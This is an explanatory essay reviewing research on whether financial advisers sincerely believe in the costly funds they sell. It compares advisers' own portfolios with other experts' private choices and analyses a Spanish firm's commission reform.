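The companion study can't settle whether advisers are sincere about costly funds. An adviser could hold 70% in shares through index funds and put clients in 70% shares through expensive ones, and the two portfolios would look identical by this measure. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this point, which is why their study also compares costs and returns.

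### Buying for show

Strategic display is when advisers follow their own advice only to persuade others to follow it. For example, an adviser might tell a client "I own this fund myself" and show an account statement as proof.

A rough calculation shows that this display could be profitable. In the 2015 draft, the average adviser had 127,100 dollars at the dealer and advised clients with 5.06 million in total. At the median trailing commission of 0.56%, of which the adviser keeps 78%, those clients bring in about 22,000 a year. An alpha of minus 3% costs the adviser about 3,800 a year, which the display would cover if it increased the adviser's business by a little over a sixth. An adviser at the median for both amounts, with 60,400 in the account and less than a million in client money, would need an increase of nearly half.

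Linnainmaa and colleagues therefore looked for signs that advisers were investing for an audience.

Advisers who leave the industry no longer have clients to persuade. Linnainmaa explains in Rational Reminder's *Episode 278* that any who had been faking their portfolios could then invest as they truly believed. More than 400 advisers in the data stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. They kept buying active funds with good recent returns, at the 58th percentile on average. Their average MER fell by 0.14 points, but only because they moved some money into bond funds, which are cheaper. Their funds still ranked at the 46th percentile for cost among funds of the same type.

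This is good evidence that advisers don't generally invest this way for show. Old holdings cannot explain the result, because the researchers measured cost and return chasing from new purchases, and advisers' annual turnover rose from 35% before they left to 53% afterward. A few advisers may have been pretending. In the 2015 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, the share of advisers' money in active funds fell from 99% to 96.8% when they left, a small but probably real drop.

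Some advisers had been clients of the same dealers before they joined the profession. If the job made them buy expensive funds, whether for show or because their firm had trained them to like them, their fees should have risen when they started. Instead, their average MER fell by 0.13 percentage points. They also chased returns slightly less as advisers than they had as clients. The researchers followed new advisers for up to ten years and found no trend in fees, return chasing or diversification.

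This comparison rules out the job as the source of the habit, but it is weaker evidence of what these people believed before they took the job. They presumably had an adviser when they were clients, and the displaced clients show how strongly an adviser influences what people buy. Some may have been following advice that they later passed on.

Display costs more for an adviser with a large account and brings in more for one with many client dollars. If it were common, advisers with a lot of their own money at stake relative to their clients' should resemble their clients less. The researchers ranked advisers by this ratio, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and estimated how the link between adviser and client changed along the scale. For return chasing, the result was roughly

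strength of the link = 0.11 + 0.25 × rank

so the link was 0.11 for advisers with the least at stake and 0.36 for those with the most. The pattern was similar for the cost of funds compared with others of their type, though not for the overall MER, where the ratio made almost no difference. It is the opposite of what one would expect from people who were sacrificing their own returns to win business. The ratio is an imperfect measure, though. An adviser with a modest account and only a few clients also ranks high, and if those clients are friends and relatives, their portfolios may be alike for other reasons.

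Finally, an adviser who wants to impress clients has to own the funds they own, and gains nothing by adding worse funds that the clients don't have. Yet the funds that only the adviser bought had higher fees, higher past returns and more avoidable risk than the ones clients bought. The researchers calculated what each adviser would have earned by copying the clients' combined portfolio, with the same exit charges and with commissions credited to the adviser. The advisers' alpha would have been minus 2.26% a year instead of minus 3.01%. Their own choices cost them 0.75 percentage points a year, or about $840 on the average account.

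This is hard to reconcile with the idea that advisers privately know better. An adviser who did might hold some bad funds for show, but would fill the rest of the account with good ones. It is still possible that the part of the portfolio advisers shared with their clients was for show.

Canadian clients who reported moderate or high financial knowledge bought more expensive funds than those who reported little, which also goes against the idea that advisers knowingly sell costly funds to people who won't notice. The planners in Hong Kong, who gave women worse advice, may have been more calculating than the Canadian advisers, or the Canadian clients may have overrated their knowledge.

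Advisers might also have bought, for themselves and their clients, whatever their dealer was promoting. In a 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this by looking at return chasing. Clients' characteristics explained 1.0% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Including the dealer's identity raised this to only 1.1%, while including the adviser's identity raised it to 16.5%. With only two dealers in the data, this doesn't rule out a sales culture that both shared.

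### Accounts elsewhere, discounts and habit

About a quarter of the advisers (1,131) had no account at their dealer. Many of these were beginners who soon quit. Advisers who went on to have more than 50 clients matter most here, and few of them are missing, since 91% had an account.

A more serious gap is the money that advisers held elsewhere. The two dealers could sell only mutual funds, so an adviser who wanted individual shares or an exchange-traded index fund would normally have needed an account at another firm, which the researchers could not see. A cynical adviser might keep a modest account at the dealer and most of the family's savings in index funds at a discount broker. Half the advisers in the 2015 draft had $60,400 or less at their dealer, while 71% reported a net worth above $200,000, though for many of them a house may account for much of that.

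The best evidence against this suspicion comes from advisers who left the industry. They kept their accounts and went on trading expensive funds in them, even though they no longer had clients and so had no reason to do it for show. But these accounts cover only part of what they owned.

Commissions also make expensive funds cheaper for an adviser than for anyone else. After loads and exit charges, the commissions advisers earned on their own purchases raised their returns by 0.66 percentage points a year, which would cut the effective cost of their funds from 2.43% to about 1.8%. An index fund at 0.2% would still have been much cheaper. The difference on the average account is about 1,760 dollars a year, so the discount is a poor reason for someone who believed in index funds to avoid them. The discount also doesn't explain what people bought before or after their careers as advisers, when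 they were not their own advisers and so should not have received the commission.

Habit is harder to rule out, because it would also produce steady behavior before, during and after a career. Many people keep buying a familiar product without ever forming a view of the alternatives. In the published article, Linnainmaa and colleagues allow for this, concluding that the advisers were either overconfident about picking good investments or unaware that passive funds would have served them better. An adviser who has never seriously thought about index funds is not lying to clients, but is sincere only in the sense of having no contrary opinion to hide. The advisers' investment accounts are good evidence that most of them did not secretly prefer index funds, but weaker evidence that they had considered index funds and rejected them.

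### Advice with no pay attached

Another way to find out what advisers believe is to ask them for advice when they have nothing to gain from it. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that did this. In 2015 a team in Germany wrote to 10,000 independent advisers and got full answers from 424. Each adviser read descriptions of five imaginary people, covering such things as age, income, debts and tolerance for risk, and said how much of a given sum each person should put into risky assets for retirement. The advisers had no commission to earn and no client to please. For comparison, 450 members of the public who had passed a short financial quiz did the same.

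Advisers who held more risky assets also recommended more of them to others, even after the researchers controlled for the adviser's age, income, risk tolerance and stock market expectations, and for the details of the imaginary client. Rumpf and colleagues think this supports the Canadian study's interpretation of advisers' accounts, because neither pay nor pressure from clients could have created the link in this study.

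This is only partial evidence of sincerity, because the question was how much to hold in risky assets, and the German advisers could answer it without revealing what they thought of active funds or their fees. Fewer than one in twenty of those invited took part, and those who did reported their own portfolios. Members of the public also recommended what they held, so the tendency is not limited to people who sell investments. The experiment makes it more plausible that advisers' own holdings reflect their honest advice, but it does not test whether the particular advice that costs clients money is honest.

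As Rumpf and colleagues describe it, a Canadian survey by d'Astous and colleagues (2022) presented highly qualified advisers with a series of imaginary clients and asked them to choose from fixed sets of options, one of which concerned investment fees. On average, the advisers responded sensibly to costs and benefits. They were also more likely to recommend products that they or their spouses owned or that they were licensed to sell, and their choices varied with how they were paid. The advisers could not earn commissions from imaginary clients, so at least some of the influence of pay must come from their beliefs or habits rather than the prospect of the next payment.

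### Sincere about the fund, not about every sale

An adviser can believe in a fund and still cheat a little in how they sell it. The 2015 draft reports evidence of this among the same kind of advisers. Once the exit charge on a back-end load fund expires, usually after seven years, an adviser can earn more by moving the client to another fund. Clients sold between 1% and 2% of such holdings in most months, but sales jumped at exactly seven years.

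In 88.5% of these sales the client bought another fund, compared with 70.9% in other months. Of those who did, 87.6% bought a fund of the same type, compared with 37.5% in other months. So most clients were probably not waiting for the charge to expire in order to spend the money or change their investments. Most moved to a front-end load version of much the same fund, often with the load waived, which typically raised the adviser's trailing commission from 0.5% to 1%. On a holding of $50,000, the adviser and the dealer would share an extra $250 a year, while the client might owe tax if the holding was outside a retirement account. Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that these trades served only the adviser.

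When an adviser and a client bought the same fund, the adviser chose the same load structure only 45% of the time. Clients had 64% of their money in back-end load versions, while advisers had 46%. This difference has an honest explanation, since advisers don't have to pay themselves a front-end load and so face a different choice. But it also shows that advisers could work out which version suited whom. Their own purchases are some evidence that they were sincere about active funds in general, but little evidence of whether they were candid about loads or the timing of a switch.

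Linnainmaa and colleagues describe what many advisers do, but they do not claim to have ruled out conflicts of interest, which may be decisive for others. In the podcast interview, Linnainmaa says that some advisers undoubtedly exploit the system, though he doesn't think they explain the broad pattern. In their review of the field, *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, Reuter and Schoar (2024) similarly treat advisers' mistaken views as one cause of poor advice, alongside conflicts of interest, lack of time and a limited choice of products.

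The results may not apply elsewhere. The two firms held about 5% of the assets in their part of the Canadian market, and their clients' funds had near-average costs, which suggests that the firms were not unusually good or bad. But bank employees who have to sell their bank's own funds and meet a sales target may be more willing than these independent advisers to sell funds they would never buy themselves.

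Canadian financial firms also helped fund the research, giving money to Alessandro Previtero for both Canadian studies and to Stephen Foerster for the companion. The dealers supplied the data on condition of anonymity, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. The researchers conclude that most advisers mean well, and infer that banning commissions would help clients less than policymakers hope. The industry has reason to welcome both conclusions, but less reason to welcome the finding that advisers lose about 3% a year on their own savings.

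Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that the conflict may lie with the firm instead of the adviser. A firm that profits from expensive funds doesn't need dishonest staff if it can hire people who already like such funds. The two dealers checked little beyond an adviser's license, so they probably didn't choose people for their beliefs. A bank that interviews, trains and promotes its own sales staff has far more opportunity to do so.

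## Comparison cases: experts who do and do not follow their own advice

The Canadian advisers put their own money into much the same funds as their clients did. That would be poor evidence that they believed their own advice if people almost always used what they sell, out of habit, loyalty or convenience. But economists who have studied the private choices of real estate agents, pharmacists, bankers and others have found that some of these groups choose quite differently from the people they serve.

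### Real estate agents selling their own homes

An American real estate agent who sells a client's house usually earns a small percentage of the price. Suppose the agent's share is 1.5%, and the house would sell for $300,000 today or 3.7% more if the owner waited another week or two. Waiting would bring in another $11,100, but the agent would get only about $167 of it and would have to keep advertising and showing the house. The agent does better by persuading the client to take the first reasonable offer. An agent selling their own house would keep most of the gain, and so has good reason to wait.

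Real estate agents seem to wait longer to sell their own homes than their clients' homes. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes. The agents' homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controls for observable differences between the houses.

Nobody recorded what the agents told their clients, though, and the gap could arise even if the agents said exactly what they believed. *Do As I Say and As I Do* (Bono, Benefield and Allen, 2021) describes one possible explanation, that agents follow their own advice about how to sell a house. If an agent tells every seller to repaint the kitchen and turn down the first offer, and only some clients listen, the agent's own house will do better than the average client's.

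Agents may also own nicer houses. Standard records give the number of bathrooms but often leave out the view or the state of the kitchen. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, recovered some of these missing details from the descriptions that agents write for listing databases. A statistical procedure picked out more than 1,000 words and phrases that helped to predict either a house's price or whether an agent owned it. Levitt and Syverson had used 61. Even a phrase with only a weak link to price can distort the comparison if it appears much more often in the listings of agents' own houses.

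Without the descriptions, agents in Phoenix and Atlanta seemed to earn a premium of 3 to 4% on their own homes. Once the researchers included them, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and became too small to distinguish from zero in Atlanta. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), also reports that the premiums found in earlier research "dissipate" with this information.

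The correction may go too far, because agents write the descriptions themselves, and an agent who takes more trouble over their own listing may get a higher price for it. Controlling for the wording would then hide some of the extra effort the comparison was supposed to detect.

*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, which uses detailed data on sellers, found evidence of a smaller premium. Sellers with a real estate license got about 1.6%, or $3,200, more for their properties, and unlicensed sellers with a close relative in the business got about the same premium. The premium was smaller where public records gave more information about the property, which suggests that inside knowledge accounts for at least part of it. If so, agents seem to share that knowledge more fully with their families than with their clients.

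*Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?* reports that agents in Singapore also paid 2.54% less for their own homes than other people paid for comparable ones. They were good at finding bargains and even better at negotiating. Their lower prices are not evidence that they misled clients, since only one buyer can get a particular bargain.

American agents probably do a little better for themselves than for their clients, though by less than the original estimate of 3.7%. It is less clear that they act against their own advice.

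### What pharmacists and chefs buy

Pharmacists differ from the public much more clearly. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same active ingredient and dose. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied whether people who understand medicines pay the difference. They used records from American households that scanned their grocery and medicine purchases between 2004 and 2011, and surveyed the shoppers about their occupations and knowledge of headache remedies.

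The average household bought a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists' households. The 9% may overstate how often pharmacists themselves choose national brands, since other household members also shop. Pharmacists who lived alone bought national brands 5% of the time, but there were only 22 of them.

Among people of similar income who bought from the same chain in the same area and quarter, pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose the store brand. The gap was about the same among people who weren't currently working, so employee discounts don't explain it.

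The difference seems to come from knowledge. Among shoppers who could name the active ingredients of all five leading brands and strongly agreed that store brands were just as safe, health professionals bought store brands about as often as everyone else. Pharmacists and physicians were not unusually thrifty, since they were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda.

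Chefs chose the store brand for 77% of their purchases of food staples, compared with 60% for the average shopper. The gap was still 12 points after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences. For most other food, being a chef made little difference. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were more likely than other shoppers to choose the store brand in 148 and the national brand in 93, but most of these differences were small enough to be chance. Chefs evidently think some brands are worth paying for, or at least like them as much as other people do.

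The study recorded purchases but not advice, so a pharmacist who buys the store brand may well recommend it to customers too. It is still a useful comparison for financial advisers because it shows that what experts buy can reveal when they think the public is overpaying. If advisers had privately viewed active funds the way pharmacists view Bayer, they should have held far more in index funds than their clients did, but Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers held slightly less.

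### Securitization managers in the housing boom

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitization. One explanation of the crisis is that people in this business knew trouble was coming but earned too much to stop. If so, they were like an adviser who knowingly sells a bad fund for the commission.

Anyone who foresaw a crash also had a personal reason to act. A buyer who puts down $100,000 on a $500,000 house loses the whole deposit on paper if prices fall by a fifth. A manager who expected that could sell and rent for a few years, or at least put off moving to a bigger house.

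In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong used records of mid-level securitization managers' own home purchases and sales to see whether they timed the market or showed caution between 2004 and 2006. On average the managers did neither, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing.

A home is also somewhere to live, and a new baby or job may matter more to the buyer than a price forecast. Managers could have doubted the loans they handled and still trusted prices in their own neighborhood. But personal circumstances can't have hidden all the effects of knowing about housing, because in a 2012 draft Cheng and colleagues found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. The managers did about as well as comparison groups with no special knowledge of housing. The lawyers may have been lucky,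 but their results suggest that a well-informed person could have done better than the managers in the same market.

The full title of a 2014 Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs*, contrasts such beliefs with "moral hazard", or taking risks because someone else will bear the loss. In the published article, Cheng and colleagues argue only that explanations of the crisis should include beliefs as well as incentives, and their evidence supports no more than that. A manager who was confident about house prices could still have approved badly documented loans because a bonus depended on the volume of business.

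### Retirement plans at advisory firms and fund companies

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, in which employees save for retirement by choosing from a menu of funds. Employers often hire a financial adviser to help design the menu. Advisers have 401(k) plans of their own, so researchers can compare the menus in those plans with the menus advisers help design for clients.

Dvorak (2015), in *Do 401k plan advisors take their own advice?*, compared advisers' own 401(k) plans with their clients' plans. Some overlap is inevitable because popular funds appear on many menus, so in a conference draft Dvorak used an average pair of plans as the baseline. Two plans with the same adviser were more likely than an average pair to hold identical funds and use the same fund families, and they tended to add and drop the same funds. The advisers' own plans resembled their clients' plans in the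 same way, and Dvorak concluded that advisers largely take their own advice.

The economist Jonathan Reuter called this resemblance reassuring in *7-Minute Discussion of "Do 401k Plan Advisors Take Their Own Advice?"* (2013). It is better evidence of the advisers' candor than of the funds' quality, since a poor fund can appear in both an adviser's plan and a client's. An adviser may also reuse funds already researched for clients to save work. Some funds appeared in clients' plans but not in their adviser's, and for those funds the adviser's own plan is no evidence that the adviser believed in them.

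Mutual fund companies also choose funds for their own employees' plans. Dvorak and Norbu studied these choices, and Union College's *Mutual funds* summarizes their findings. The companies mostly offered their own funds. Outside funds were usually a small part of the average employee's portfolio and filled gaps in the company's range. Companies whose own funds had higher expense ratios were the most likely to include competitors' funds.

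Employees can choose only from the menu they are given, so the money they keep in their employer's funds is weak evidence of what they believe. The company also has its own reasons to fill the menu with its funds, since it earns fees on its employees' savings and would be embarrassed if they all invested with a rival. Offering a competitor's fund anyway is better evidence of what a company thinks of its own, and the expensive companies did this most.

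Fund companies favor their own funds even in the 401(k) plans they service for other employers. In *It Pays to Set the Menu*, Bilney (2017) summarizes research finding that these plans were less likely to drop a badly performing fund run by the company servicing the plan than an equally bad fund run by another company. The company profits from the fees, while the savers bear the cost. The same interest in fees could explain why a fund company puts its own funds on its staff's menu, even if nobody there thought they were the best available.

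### What separates the groups

The groups that chose differently for themselves may have known more, had more privacy, or faced less pressure from an employer. The studies did not measure these conditions directly, so the last three columns of the table are judgments based on the nature of each job.

| Group | Own choices | Could they readily learn the better choice? | Could clients or the employer see what they chose? | Did the employer favor that choice? |
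|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate agents | Probably a little better than their clients' | Yes, from frequent sales | Partly | No obvious reason to |
| Pharmacists | Much cheaper than the public's | Yes, from training and labels | Rarely | Yes, if their store sells its own brand |
| Chefs | Cheaper for staples, similar for most other food | Yes for staples, less so where taste matters | Rarely | No obvious reason to |
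| Securitization managers | No more cautious than other people's | Only with difficulty before prices fell | Rarely | No obvious reason to |
| 401(k) advisers | Similar to their clients' | Fees yes, future returns no | Yes | Probably |
| Fund companies, for their staff | Mostly their own funds | Fees yes, future returns no | Yes | Yes |

Differences in knowledge explain these cases best. Real estate agents see many houses sell and can learn within weeks how much waiting a little longer adds to the price. Pharmacists can read on the label that two pills have the same ingredient. Chefs shop differently from other people mainly when the products are nearly identical, such as sugar. The securitization managers had no such clear evidence, since rising prices seemed to prove the optimists right for several years.

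Financial advisers would also struggle to learn from experience. Suppose an adviser's portfolio falls behind by 2% a year on average because of its costs, but its return also swings by about 8% a year for reasons unrelated to the wider market, as the Canadian advisers' portfolios did. After *T* years the margin of error on the average gap is roughly

2 × 8% / √*T*

which does not shrink to 2% until *T* reaches 64. An adviser who relied on their own results would retire long before they could tell the cost of the fund from bad luck.

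But advisers don't have to learn from their own results. Pharmacists learn in training that Bayer is ordinary aspirin, and an adviser could learn about fund costs from published fees and the records of thousands of funds. So what a profession teaches its members may matter, and not only how quickly they see results. The real estate lawyers' case suggests the same, since they had no more warning from prices than the securitization managers and still did better.

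Privacy alone does not make experts depart from what they sell. Investors who bought mortgage securities had little reason to look up where the managers lived, yet the managers bought houses like everyone else. It is less clear whether an audience makes experts conform. The 401(k) advisers and fund companies had an audience, and their plans mostly matched what they sold, but they were also choosing among funds whose future returns nobody knew. Either the audience or that uncertainty could explain the match.

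Real estate agents are only a limited comparison. Liu and colleagues explain that American agents who sell their own property must tell potential buyers that the owner has a license, so the sale is not entirely private. But holding out for a good price doesn't embarrass an agent, because it doesn't contradict what they tell clients in public. A financial adviser who recommends active funds and owns only index funds would have much more to explain. None of these studies covers experts who plainly know better and would lose business if their clients found out.

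There is even less evidence about employers. Only the fund companies had an obvious interest in where their employees' savings went, and even the expensive ones allowed some competitors' funds. Experts can also act like believers without pressure from their employers, as securitization managers did when they chose to buy bigger houses.

The pharmacists are also a poor test of whether experts will go against their employer's interest. CVS invites customers to compare its aspirin with Bayer. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone shopped for headache remedies like a pharmacist or physician and prices stayed the same, store-brand profits would rise by about 5% of total spending on these remedies. A pharmacist at such a chain can buy and recommend the cheap pills while serving the employer's interest. A commission-paid adviser who came to prefer index funds would have to give up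 income to recommend them. None of these studies changed anyone's pay, so we can't tell from them whether the securitization managers would have been as confident about housing in a different job.

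## Influence: how advice moves when pay changes

In January 2018 a Spanish investment firm changed what its advisers earned on each of its funds without changing clients' fees. This let economists measure influence, meaning a change in advice caused by a change in pay.

Pay can influence an adviser's recommendations without making the adviser dishonest. It can affect which fund an adviser bothers to study or mentions first. It can also change the recommendation when an adviser thinks two funds are about equally good for a client. If the adviser recommends the one that pays slightly more, then switches when the firm raises the pay on the other, pay has changed the advice, but the adviser has never recommended a fund they thought was worse. Another adviser might make the same switch knowing that the second fund is worse. Evidence of influence therefore doesn't refute the Canadian evidence that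 most advisers believe in the expensive funds they sell.

### Two pay contracts at one firm

Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives on Clients' Investments*, followed the firm's 165 advisers and 6,133 of their clients from 2015 to 2020. The figures below come from this 2021 draft. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version under the same title in April 2026.

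The advisers were self-employed but worked only for this firm. They had no salary and no fiduciary duty. The firm ran its own actively managed funds and charged clients a yearly management fee, typically 1.5%, but nothing for buying or selling. It paid the adviser a share of this fee as a trailing commission.

The size of the share depended largely on when the adviser had joined. In 2010 the firm decided to pay the same share on every fund, but it could not get its existing advisers to renegotiate, so only new recruits received the flat share. Advisers on the older contracts typically got a high share on about two-thirds of the funds, a lower share on a quarter and a still lower share on the rest. Both arrangements continued until January 2018, when MiFID II, a set of European Union rules on investor protection, took effect and the firm moved everyone to the flat share.

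Battiston and colleagues illustrate the change with two imaginary funds:

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Client's yearly fee, before and after | 1% | 2% |
| Pay of an adviser hired before 2010, until 2018 | 0.7% (a 70% share) | 0.9% (a 45% share) |
| Pay of the same adviser from 2018 | 0.5% (a 50% share) | 1% (a 50% share) |
| Pay of an adviser hired later, before and after | 0.5% | 1% |

If a client has €20,000 in each fund, the reform cuts the longer-serving adviser's yearly pay from €140 to €100 on fund A and raises it from €180 to €200 on fund B. The client still pays €200 on fund A and €400 on fund B, so the reform gives the client no new reason to prefer either fund.

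The adviser's pay becomes more lopsided in this example, whereas across the firm's real funds it became more balanced, by the researchers' measure. Advisers still earned more from expensive funds than from cheap ones.

### Separating pay from taste

Even before the reform, clients held more of the funds that paid their advisers well. When an adviser's trailing commission on a fund was 0.26 percentage points higher, a typical difference, the client had about €2,000 more in it, or half the average holding. But the higher pay may not have caused this. A contract that paid well on an Asian fund might have attracted advisers who were optimistic about Asia, and they might have found clients who agreed with them.

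With the reform, the researchers could rule out such explanations by comparing changes. Suppose two clients each had €10,000 in fund A and €10,000 in fund B in 2017. By 2019, the client of a longer-serving adviser has €9,000 in A and €13,000 in B, while the client of a newer adviser has €10,000 in A and €11,000 in B.

1. Compare each client's holdings with the same client's earlier holdings. The first client has €1,000 less in A and €3,000 more in B. This removes lasting tastes, because a client who always liked B liked it in 2017 too.
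2. Compare the two funds. B has gained €4,000 relative to A for the first client. This removes anything that affected the client's savings as a whole, such as an inheritance.
3. Subtract the same gap for the second client, whose adviser's pay didn't change. That gap is €1,000 and reflects whatever made B more popular in general. The remaining €3,000 is the estimated effect of the pay change.

The researchers made this comparison for all clients, funds and months at once with an equation of the form

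holding = *λ* × pay + *a* + *b* + *c* + chance

where *a* is a constant for each client in each fund, *b* a constant for each client in each month, and *c* a constant for each fund in each month. They measured holdings and pay on scales that capture proportional changes, which makes *λ* an elasticity, the percentage by which the holding changes when pay changes by 1%.

The estimate of *λ* was 0.494, meaning that a 10% rise in the adviser's trailer, for example from 1% to 1.1% of the holding, increased the client's holding by about 4.9%. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 9%, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The same rise in pay made a client 0.44 percentage points more likely to own the fund at all, where the average likelihood was 19%.

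The timing of the shift in clients' holdings suggests that MiFID II's other requirements did not cause it. These included clearer charges, better-qualified advisers, records of conversations, and surveys to check that investments were suitable. The firm introduced most of these measures gradually, whereas clients' holdings began to shift around the start of 2018 and settled after about eighteen months. Before 2018, clients had not been moving toward the funds on which their advisers' pay was about to rise.

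The newer advisers provided another check, since they faced the same rules without a change in pay. If the other rules had made funds that paid advisers well less attractive, these advisers' clients should have moved away from those funds after 2018. They did not, and on one of three measures they moved slightly toward those funds.

### Where the money moved

Existing clients brought in more new money and put more of it into the funds on which their adviser's pay had risen, rather than selling other funds to buy them. The effect was about three times as large among new clients, for whom a 10% rise in the trailer increased the initial holding by about 15%. The published article confirms that advisers brought in new money and directed it to the better-paying funds. It also finds that they attracted more new clients, which the draft did not find.

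If the advisers had come to think that the better-paying funds were better investments, one might expect them to move some existing money too, especially as the firm charged nothing for selling. But they would have had to tell existing clients that their earlier advice was no longer right, which they didn't have to do with new clients. Existing clients may also have been slow to act.

When people who became clients after 2018 made their first investments, they did not buy more of the funds on which their adviser had previously earned higher pay. If years of higher pay had left advisers with a settled preference for those funds, these clients should still have bought more of them. Whatever had led these advisers to favor the funds no longer affected their advice to new clients after the contract ended.

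Among existing clients, those who said they understood investment funds responded much less to changes in their adviser's pay. Clients responded more if they had joined the firm before 2007, or if their first name and their adviser's were both Catalan or both Spanish. Battiston and colleagues suggest that trust makes clients easier to influence, but caution that these clients may have differed in other ways.

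To estimate the cost to clients, the draft uses a model in which the adviser cares partly about the client's welfare and partly about pay. If *φ* is the weight on the client's welfare, between 0 and 1, the adviser presents each fund as if its expected return were

honest estimate + ((1 − *φ*) / *φ*) × extra pay

where extra pay is the fund's trailer minus the average trailer across the adviser's funds. An adviser who weighs the two equally would describe a fund that pays 0.3 points more than average as if it would return 0.3 points more. The client then chooses the mix of risk and return that looks best on these inflated estimates.

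By this calculation, advisers' pay reduced new clients' welfare by close to 9% before the reform and existing clients' by about 6%. The reform cut the loss by more than half for new clients and by nearly a fifth for existing ones. Among clients who said they understood funds, the losses were only 3.4% and 1.3%. These numbers depend heavily on the model, which assumes that clients would have chosen the ideal mix for themselves if their adviser had given them honest estimates. In the model, the adviser deliberately inflates the estimate, but an adviser who believed it would produce the same portfolios and the same loss, so we can't infer from these numbers whether advisers were sincere.

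### Pay and the adviser's own holdings

Battiston and colleagues also had data on what the advisers and their close families owned. Like the Canadian researchers, they used advisers' own holdings to measure belief, and they added the adviser's holding of each fund to the equation to compare the effect of belief with that of pay. The elasticity for pay barely changed, from 0.494 to 0.492. The elasticity for the adviser's own holding was 0.026, meaning that clients held about 0.3% more of a fund when their adviser held 10% more of it. The researchers concluded that, at this firm at least, pay distorted clients' investments more than advisers' beliefs did.

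This may understate the effect of belief, because the equation gives each client a constant for each fund. If an adviser has always admired fund A, owns a lot of it and puts every client into it, the constant absorbs all of this and the adviser's belief appears to have no effect. Only changes in the adviser's holding count. The Canadian researchers compared advisers with one another, so lasting differences in belief did count. But their advisers were all paid in much the same way, so pay could explain little. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look.

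The two elasticities are also hard to compare because a 10% change in pay is a much bigger event than a 10% change in someone's holding of a fund. If an adviser who owned none of a fund buys €10,000 of it, the equation predicts that clients will hold about 29% more of the fund, because this is a very large change on the researchers' scale, with amounts in euros. Pay would have to rise by nearly 70% to have the same effect. This calculation is rough because percentage changes are unreliable when a holding starts at zero, but it shows that comparing 0.03 with 0.49 exaggerates the difference.

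The Spanish data also could not show whether belief in active management affected the advice, because all the firm's own funds were active and clients had about 92% of their money in them. Preferring one of these funds to another is different from believing that good managers beat the market.

It would help to know whether the advisers moved their own savings toward the funds that now paid them more. Neither the draft nor the abstract of the published article reports this directly, but the draft's estimates imply a rough answer. If an equation leaves out the adviser's own holding, the estimated effect of pay absorbs whatever part of that holding moves with pay. Let *r* be the elasticity of the adviser's own holding with respect to pay. Then

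0.494 = 0.492 + 0.026 × *r*

which makes *r* about 0.08, or between 0.04 and 0.12 allowing for rounding. When pay on a fund rose by 10%, advisers' own holdings of it rose by about 0.8%, compared with 4.9% for their clients' holdings.

That gap suggests that pay changed what advisers recommended more than what they thought was worth owning. If they had become convinced that the better-paying funds were superior, they would probably have bought more for themselves. But the evidence is weak, because the calculation gives no margin of error and any advisers who kept no savings at the firm would lower the figure. Others may have had little new money to invest, and even clients left their old money where it was.

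### When a better choice was available

An adviser choosing between two of the Spanish firm's funds can usually find a reason to recommend either one. It is harder to argue that an adviser sincerely believed the advice when the client had a plainly better option.

Some of the Canadian advisers' trades were of this kind. Linnainmaa and colleagues showed in a 2015 draft that many advisers moved clients into a near-identical fund as soon as the exit charge on the old one expired, which typically doubled the trailing commission. But advisers seldom took all the commission they could. Of the clients who switched funds at the seven-year mark, only 17.7% went into another fund with an exit charge, compared with 78% of those who switched earlier.

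If a client's holding of 50,000 Canadian dollars kept its value, leaving it in the old fund would earn the adviser 1,750 dollars in trailers over the next seven years. Moving it to a front-end load fund with the load waived would earn 3,500. Moving it to another fund with an exit charge would earn 4,250, most of it at once, but would lock the client in again, and newspapers had warned readers about that trade. The advisers usually chose the front-end load fund, which increased their pay and left the client free to sell. They may have felt that this did no harm, since the client's fees stayed much the same, or worried that a client facing new exit charges would complain.

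Mark Egan's *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019) is about convertible bonds, which can turn into company shares under set conditions. Like the Indian endowment policies, some of these bonds were dominated, meaning that investors could have bought an otherwise identical bond on better terms. Brokers had an incentive to sell the worse bond because it paid them more. Battiston and colleagues note that this case is useful because a dominated bond has no hidden advantage to justify its price, whereas expensive funds may come with extra services that a researcher can't see.

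An optimistic view of the company wouldn't justify the worse bond either, because the better one would gain just as much if the company did well. A broker who recommended the worse bond either knew that a better version existed or hadn't looked. A broker who hadn't looked could still be sincere, but higher pay on the worse bond gives brokers less reason to look. Egan's data cover products rather than individual brokers' contracts and clients, so they can't show how many brokers knew.

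### Would better-aligned pay improve advice?

People who want to end commissions can cite the Spanish reform as evidence that advice improves when advisers have better incentives. The published article reports that more balanced pay led clients to hold cheaper and better-diversified portfolios. This didn't require retraining the advisers or changing their view of investing, and the firm kept the trailing commission.

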